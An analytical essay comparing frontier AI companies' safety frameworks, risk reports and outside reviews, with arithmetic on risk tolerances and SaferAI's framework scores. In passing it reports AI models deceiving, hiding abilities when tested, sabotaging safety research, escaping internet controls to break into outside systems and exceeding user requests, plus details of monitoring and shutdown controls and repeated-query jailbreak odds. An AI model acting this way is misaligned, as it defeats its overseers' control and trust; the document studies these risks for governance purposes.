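Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It writes in its changelog that these reports "quantify risk", but the headline ratings are given in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, judged the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

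In its first full risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed eight pathways from misalignment to harm. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company's control or sabotage government decisions. These pathways serve the same purpose as the branches in a nuclear event tree.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, most of which express likelihood in words rather than numbers. It says that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". If a model did have such misalignment, the report says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

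Readers can translate such words very differently. For a catastrophe of this kind, the model would need to be misaligned, be able to act covertly and get past the safeguards. One reader might put these chances at 5%, 20% and 40%:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.004, or one in 250

Another might choose 0.1%, 5% and 30%:

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.000015, or about one in 67,000

Both choices are reasonable readings of the English words, and either reader might call the result low.

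Multiplying the chances could also overlook a common cause. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognised tests could both behave well in them and conceal its abilities. The evidence for the first two chances would then be wrong together, much as one power cut stopped both electric pumps in the reactor example.

Even the company can easily miss the difference between neighbouring ratings. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the safety document for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in a later section.

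Anthropic is somewhat clearer about severity. It uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, for harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it now specifies consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. This describes the harm but is not a full risk tolerance, because it gives no maximum probability or time period.

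After judging each threat, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy has no formula for this and no upper limit like the British one for nuclear risk, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify any risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board.

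### The August report and its reviewers

The 186-page August report covers the period up to 15 July 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the report's four risk ratings got worse, though none is above "low". Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models now do so well on its best tests that the scores are not very informative.

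The most serious disclosure was about biological weapons. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with such weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), and Anthropic didn't notice. Anthropic retroactively changed its February verdict on this threat to a worse one.

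An aviation engineer would call this a hidden failure. In the FAA example, 1,000 hours between checks was too long, and Anthropic's filters were off for about 8,000 hours. The February rating turned out to depend on a safeguard that was partly missing. To build a risk model that included how often each safeguard is out of action, somebody would have had to ask how the company would find out.

Anthropic did disclose the failure publicly, however, and its policy requires it to report such lapses. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises the company, sees the report as a moderately positive sign. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that people should have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that the company would be willing to reveal them.

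METR reviewed two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

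For the section on automated research, METR had much more access, including to other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR therefore accepted the overall rating while doubting one of the judgements behind it, which is easier when the rating is a word that covers a wide range.

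Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

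*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify them. The policy does bar reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there, and METR's partial disagreement about the threshold suggests that it is willing to contradict the company. But Gyges is right about authority. Neither of METR's reviews could have stopped a release. METR published them about ten and twelve weeks after the report, whereas a nuclear inspector reads the safety case before the reactor starts.

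### The argument from competition

Anthropic justifies its February 2026 change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so no developer can prevent it alone. If the careful developers stop while others continue, Anthropic argues, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

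Invented numbers show when this holds. Suppose five developers each have a fifth of all users. Four of them each cause 0.001 mass-casualty attacks a year, and the careful fifth causes 0.0004, for a total of 0.0044. If the careful developer stops and all its users move to the others, the total rises to 0.005. If its users simply do without, the total falls to 0.004. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if more than 40% of the users move:

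0.004 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0044

If the pause also persuades one of the others to stop, and no customers switch, the total falls to 0.003. The collective action argument therefore depends on predictions about what customers and competitors will do. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of that situation.

Anthropic may argue that the marginal risk of its models is small, meaning that they add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If it considers the total risk from the industry high and justifies going ahead partly on this ground, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays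 a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, must both approve the report.

Anthropic must also admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to total risk, so a reader would at least learn that the total was high.

But a company that judges itself against its competitors has no fixed standard. In the example, the careful developer could let its own risk more than double, from 0.0004 to 0.0009, and still be safer than everybody else. If the others then relaxed their standards too, it could relax further. Each could truthfully report that it was no worse than its rivals while the total risk kept growing. The policy does require Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. But Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model in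 the meantime, and the rule has no effect if no competitor improves. A fixed tolerance for total risk would prevent this gradual increase, but it might also stop only the developers who honour it.

### The dispute over the dropped promise

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got a different impression.

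Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke a promise many people had relied on for important decisions. Karnofsky is right that the company had reserved a way out. But Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment in the first lines of version 2.2, and few readers would expect a commitment to lapse because competitors hadn't made one. Anthropic had also joined the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop, with no exception for a developer whose competitors continue.

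The old promise may have been weaker than it looked, since Anthropic decided what was acceptable and could rewrite the safeguards. Losing it still matters, because a critic who pointed to a missing safeguard under version 2.2 could say that the company had to stop. Under version 3.4, the company can reply that the safeguard was a recommendation for the industry.

The criticism grew louder as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In October 2026 the company warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). On 18 November critics published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).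 The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the withdrawn promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI development to go faster. Max Tegmark also signed, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he chairs, criticised Anthropic for the same race, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

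Twelve days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed much the same charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He explains that Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, not to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He concedes that setting an example works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He still considers pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead, but he wants laws that would slow development down.

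In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This suggests that the company will sometimes slow down without a binding promise. But a pause in general release doesn't stop a company from using new models internally, and according to the policy, the near-term danger from misaligned AI is greatest inside the major AI companies. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, and without a stated risk tolerance, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether the pause began early enough or when it should end.

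## OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: thresholds without probabilities

Anthropic's main American competitors have a similar gap in their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each name catastrophes they want to prevent and promise to limit the risk, but none has published how high a probability of catastrophe it would accept. xAI came closest in August 2025, when it set numerical limits for two tests, but it left both out of the framework it adopted in June 2026.

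The companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model neared a danger threshold, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

### OpenAI: how much harm, but not how likely

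OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI wrote it to prevent severe harm, which by its definition means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

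This definition gives a figure for severity, which Anthropic mostly doesn't, but no probability or time period. One safety team might put the yearly chance of such a disaster at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, and both could conclude that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that OpenAI generally doesn't state how much assurance its safeguards have to provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

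In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the new laws. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document has a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework, since it includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

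Disasters of such different sizes would normally have different tolerances. Under the Dutch nuclear formula, the permitted yearly probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. The limit would be 4 × 10⁻⁷ for an accident with 50 deaths and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one with 2,000, which is 1,600 times stricter. OpenAI promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels" without giving a probability for either size.

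The new framework sorts capabilities into three tiers. OpenAI says its tiers for hacking and for weapons quantify what a model can do, but it defines them in words. For example, a model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines the baseline more exactly, as the tools available in 2021, so a stronger model from a competitor doesn't make OpenAI's model look safer.

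To place a model in a tier, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks that it chose beforehand. A low score can help show that the model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It treats the abilities it finds in testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. The numbers OpenAI uses internally are test scores rather than probabilities, and it doesn't publish the pass marks in the framework.

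If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it had. It did this with a model called Astra on 7 August 2026, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold for hacking, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

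This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because the burden of not knowing falls on the developer. But the rule only determines when stronger safeguards are needed. A model with a 5% chance of having the dangerous ability and a model with a 90% chance would both trigger it, and neither probability determines how good the safeguards have to be.

OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might invalidate that reasoning. A nuclear inspector would recognise this as part of a safety case, but would also expect a figure to compare the risk with and the authority to reject the argument. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can override. The Future of Life Institute wants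 OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to do so.

### Google DeepMind: no acceptance criteria for misalignment

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Each one describes an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, such as giving a group with few resources real help with a biological weapon. Before releasing a model that reaches such a level, the company has to argue that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. It hasn't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk either.

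*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework in 2025. The Future of Life Institute has since credited the company with covering manipulation, misalignment and its internal use of models. But Google DeepMind had declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment. It could describe abilities that would help a model undermine human control, but could not say when it would consider the risk too high.

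There is a good reason for this. An analyst can at least try to count the people who want to build a biological weapon and the steps they would need to complete, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating how often a model with hidden goals would act on those goals. OpenAI is in much the same position, since it describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those for self-improving AI.

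A company that gives no probability could still set fixed requirements, as aviation regulators do for evacuation equipment. For example, it could refuse to use any model whose actions it can't monitor or that it has caught disabling the monitoring. Outsiders could check compliance with such a rule more easily than an estimate of misalignment.

Without fixed criteria, a lot depends on who decides. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the company's executives. It recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

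### Meta: the word "uniquely"

In the framework it published in February 2025, Meta started from outcomes instead of abilities. It named several catastrophes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and worked backwards to the steps that could cause them. Engineers begin a fault tree the same way, but they then estimate how likely each step is. Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable somebody to carry out the whole sequence. If it would, and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing the model. If the model only gave significant help, Meta would keep it from the public until it had reduced the risk.

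"Uniquely" makes this a strict test of marginal risk. Suppose two companies each finish a model that would let an amateur build a biological weapon. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, because an amateur who couldn't get one could use the other. Both companies could conclude that they hadn't crossed the threshold, although the danger didn't exist before they built the models. The test also favours later developers, since a model can't uniquely enable an attack if a competitor has already released an equivalent model.

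A second model can still add to the danger, for example if it has weaker safeguards or more users than the first. Meta has also released the weights of many of its models, and nobody can recall weights once they are downloaded. If the competitor later fixes its own model, copies of Meta's would remain available and might well be the only ones still posing that danger.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's newer framework describes in more detail how the company identifies risks and models threats, and includes provisions on loss of control. The institute still wants Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to set up audits to check whether it follows the framework.

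### xAI: two limits in figures

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different path. xAI (2025) issued a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models "not currently in development", and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In the meantime, in July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a new model's safety tests. xAI published its first model card together with the finished framework in August, about six weeks after the launch. Depending on when work on Grok 4 began, the draft may not have covered it at all.

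In the final version of 20 August, xAI (2025) removed the restriction to future models. It also described "quantitative thresholds" that it "may utilize". A critical blog post published soon afterwards, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes both limits that xAI set for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests that xAI wants it to refuse because the answers could help somebody cause serious harm.
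- The model must give dishonest answers less than half of the time on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else.

No other large developer had given outsiders such clear pass marks for releasing a model. xAI called them its "risk acceptance criteria", so they are risk thresholds in form. But they limit how often a model behaves badly in a test, not how often people are harmed.

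### Why a test score is not a risk

An attacker can ask more than once. If a model answers each restricted query with a probability of 5%, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Someone who asks 14 times has about a 50% chance of getting an answer, and someone who asks 60 times has about a 95% chance.

The invented example from the proposal for a numerical tolerance shows how this affects the risk. With 20 attackers a year, a model with no safeguards added 0.018 mass-casualty attacks a year, and the tolerance was 0.001. Suppose a single answer gives an attacker all the help the model can provide.

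| Attempts per attacker | Chance of at least one answer | Attacks added per year | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0009 | Just under |
| 14 | 51% | 0.009 | 9 times too high |
| 60 | 95% | 0.017 | 17 times too high |

The test score is the same in every row.

The assumption of independence may also be wrong. A model could meet the limit by refusing 19 questions every time and answering the twentieth every time. Repeating a refused question would then be useless, but an attacker who needed the twentieth answer would get it at the first attempt. The average over all questions would be the same for a model that answers every question 5% of the time. The average also doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are. They might contain facts from a school textbook or explain the step at which most attackers would otherwise fail.

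A score can therefore overstate a model's danger as well as understate it. If an attack requires 30 correct answers in a row and xAI bans anybody who asks a few suspicious questions, a 5% answer rate might be very safe. To find out, xAI would need a risk model that includes how many attackers there are, how persistent they are, how much each answer helps them and how likely xAI is to catch them.

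Lowering the rate at which a model answers harmful requests helps, but it gives limited protection against repeated attempts. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in its chat test. When users tried to trick it, it answered 1% or 2% of them, depending on the version. At 2%, an even chance of at least one answer takes 35 independent attempts, compared with 14 at the higher rate, but a program can make 35 attempts in a few minutes.

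The same model had a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm, a test in which models can use tools to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. This didn't breach xAI's limit of 1 in 20, because that limit applied to restricted queries and AgentHarm covers many kinds of misconduct. But the gap between 2% and 30% shows how much the violation rate depends on the test. A company that picks its own test can set a strict limit on something its models already do well.

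The MASK limit was looser and less relevant. A model could lie in 49 of 100 test situations and pass. The AI Lab Watch version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This seems right for the most worrying case, a model that understands it is being tested and could answer honestly, then deceive people later when it matters. But a model that tells customers what its instructions require might score badly without endangering anybody.

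xAI soon made an exception to this limit. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, it wrote that the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns", because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The framework had no exception for programming models. It is also an odd place for one, since a model that writes and runs code has more ways to escape human control than one that only chats.

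Still, because xAI had published the limit, an outsider could compare it with the results and point out the discrepancy, which would have been impossible if xAI had only promised to keep the risk acceptable.

### What xAI removed in 2026

xAI (2025) replaced the August framework on 31 December 2025, and replaced it again on 30 June 2026. In the current version, xAI (2026) no longer gives either limit among its conditions for accepting a risk. Instead, it promises to proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", with a margin of security. It defines neither term in numbers.

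Some of the changes look like progress. xAI now lists four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It commits to a full assessment at least once a year and says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for each risk. The evaluations are a precondition for public release. The Future of Life Institute, which collected its evidence up to 3 June, had criticised xAI for having no procedure that connected a breached threshold to a release decision. The June framework makes that connection on paper, but xAI has removed the figures, so there is no longer a published limit that a model could breach.

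xAI also seems unsure about its own method. It calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and admits that their probabilities are hard to predict directly. That is a fair description of the problem, but it sits uneasily with the promise to estimate the probability of every risk and to release a model only if the result is acceptable.

Two sentences in xAI's framework about how the company decides whether to accept residual risk are identical to sentences in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published a month earlier. One of them includes the words "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document defines such tiers in several pages of tables. xAI's document doesn't define any, though the company may have tiers that it hasn't published. This is a clear example of the borrowing that Khlaaf and Myers West complained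 about.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports the opposite view, that a company can slow its own development without publishing a numerical risk tolerance. In July, one of its research models bypassed controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

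On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

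Jain's explanation was about the model's behavior, but the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern capabilities and would have called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI thus made its most visible safety decision of the year by a standard that its framework doesn't specify.

The standard seems to have been at least partly relative. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately. A rule that no model may be worse than the last one has some appeal, since it needs no estimate of absolute risk and resembles the European transport rule for new systems.

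The transport rule compares risks, but OpenAI compared test scores, and risk can rise even when the score stays the same. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in one of every 1,000 tasks. If users give it a million tasks a day, it oversteps 1,000 times a day. If its successor has the same score but is useful enough that people give it three million tasks a day, it oversteps 3,000 times. Each overstep may also do more damage, because the new model is more capable and has access to more systems. The developer would have to keep improving the score to keep the risk constant. A relative standard also gives no protection if the predecessor was already too dangerous.

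OpenAI probably had a standard that could stop a release, at least when the cost was moderate. It could fall back on the earlier version of the model, so holding back this update probably cost it less than holding back the first model of a new generation would have. The decision could have had other motives, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety. However, the Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it, which doesn't look like a publicity campaign, and cancelling a planned launch is expensive even if it also has advantages.

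### Numbers for the controls

On 18 November, OpenAI described its approach more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release to the public. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop the training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's own code, so its behaviour matters more.

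The document's figures describe the controls. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In August it had said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up something worrying. After the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

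These are good examples of key control indicators, and an outsider can compare them with events. On 20 September a model in training reached an outside chatbot it shouldn't have had access to. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If the alert belonged to the most serious category, the staff missed their own deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

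To estimate risk from such figures, OpenAI would have to know how much harm a model could do before anybody stopped it. A delay of 35 seconds may matter little if a model is slowly searching for a way out, but be far too long if it has already found one and only needs to copy a password. Aviation engineers connect delay to harm when they calculate how long a hidden failure may go unnoticed. OpenAI has published the delay but not an estimate of the harm a model could do in that time.

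OpenAI wants to bring its methods closer to those of older safety-critical industries. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects it to be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A proper safety case also needs a threshold set beforehand, so OpenAI would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate.

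In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Like OpenAI's other thresholds, such a limit would restrict what an AI system can do without specifying how much risk is acceptable below that limit.

### A standard without a public number

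xAI had two public limits and explained away a result that conflicted with one of them. OpenAI cancelled a launch over deception, although it had no public limit for it. Publishing a number is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to restrain itself, which is a problem for anyone who judges developers by whether they publish one.

Regulators in older industries also make important decisions without comparing a risk with a limit, as they did with Oklo's reactor and still do with aviation software. But in both cases, someone other than the applicant decides. OpenAI set the bar for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and decided itself that the model had failed. It could have decided that the model had passed, and outsiders might never have learned that there was a problem.

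If OpenAI releases its next model without incident, the public can't tell whether the model met the company's private standard easily, met it narrowly, or passed because somebody had lowered the standard. Commercial pressure would be strongest for a model that was far ahead of its competitors, so a modest update is a poor test of how the company would act under that pressure.

A developer could close much of this gap without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Before testing a model, it could publish which tests of behaviour count towards release and the score required on each. Afterwards, it could publish the results, including those of models it holds back. People could then see whether it had changed its pass mark between models. Some companies would choose easy tests, as xAI arguably did with MASK, and publishing every question would let developers train their models to pass.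 An outside evaluator could keep the questions secret and publish only the scores.

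## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

SaferAI, the French nonprofit whose researchers proposed that AI developers state a risk tolerance, has also checked whether they do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies out of 100%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. These maturity ratings measure how complete and developed a company's risk management is, not how dangerous its models are.

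### From 65 criteria to one score

SaferAI rated the companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and had done so. These were Cohere, the five developers already discussed, Amazon, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had published nothing and got no score. This favors them, since a score of 8% looks worse than no score.

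The yardstick is the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which Stelling and colleagues broke down into 65 criteria. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers the search for known and unknown dangers, and the risk models that connect those dangers to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the risk tolerance, and the key risk indicators and key control indicators that put it into practice.
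- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge them and who checks that the company follows its own rules.

SaferAI gives each company one of seven marks on each criterion. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% for increasingly thorough treatment. The highest possible standard gets 100%. The steps are smaller at both ends because SaferAI thinks the difference between nothing and almost nothing deserves precision, while differences in the middle are coarser.

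One researcher scored the first three dimensions for every company, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the marks, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This produced 780 marks, and an appendix gives the reasoning for each one, with quotations from the framework where there was something to quote. A reader can therefore rebuild any score. This is how OpenAI got 16% for setting a risk tolerance:

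| Part and weight | Criterion | Mark | SaferAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition (80%) | States a tolerance, at least in words | 50% | Defines "severe harm" and describes disasters to avoid, but doesn't link its thresholds to the definition |
| Definition (80%) | Gives a probability for a described scenario | 10% | Shows some awareness of quantities but gives no probability |
| Definition (80%) | Gives both probability and severity in numbers | 0% | "Thousands of people" is vague and has no probability attached |
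| Process (20%) | Consults the public or regulators | 0% | No evidence |
| Process (20%) | Justifies departures from other industries' norms | 0% | No evidence |

Criteria within the same part count equally:

definition = (50% + 10% + 0%) ÷ 3 = 20%

process = (0% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 0%

setting a tolerance = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%

This score makes up 35% of the dimension called risk analysis and evaluation. The other 65% is for turning a tolerance into indicators and matching safeguards, where OpenAI got 34%:

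0.35 × 16% + 0.65 × 34% ≈ 28%

The average of this 28% and OpenAI's scores in the other three dimensions (32%, 38% and 35%) is its total of 33%.

By the same arithmetic, if OpenAI stated a yearly probability and a severity as clearly as the criteria ask, its mark for definition would rise to 100% and its total to about 39%. But the criteria don't limit how high the probability may be. A company could consult the public, announce that it would accept a 10% yearly chance of a million deaths, and still get 90% for setting a tolerance, without explaining why its tolerance was so far from those of other industries.

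### The results

| Company | Total | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Setting a tolerance (part of analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 4% |
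| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| Best marks combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 23% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that matches the best mark any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues call its total of 54% the "peer ceiling". This is three times the median, so they suggest that low scores may reflect what companies chose to adopt more than what is feasible. Even Cohere contributes to the total, with the top mark for deciding which risks are severe and probable enough to prioritize.

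Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got the best marks on 16 of the criteria. The leading developers might learn from these companies. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that these companies may have scored well because developers with weaker models face less pressure to carry out what they promise. For instance, a company can more easily promise an annual outside audit when its models are nowhere near a danger threshold. If so, the ceiling is weaker evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI could do.

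Taking the best of twelve marks also favors marks that the raters mistakenly set too high. If each mark had an independent one-in-ten chance of being a step too high, the chance that at least one of the twelve was too high would be 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. The real ceiling is therefore probably somewhat below 54%, though such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 18% and 54%.

### The missing tolerance

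Every company scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance, and none got any credit for stating both a probability and a severity in numbers. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it describes fairly clearly which outcomes it wants to prevent, though not how unlikely they have to be. xAI scored 0% on whether it attaches a probability to a harm, which seems right, because the two numerical limits in its August 2025 framework were for test scores.

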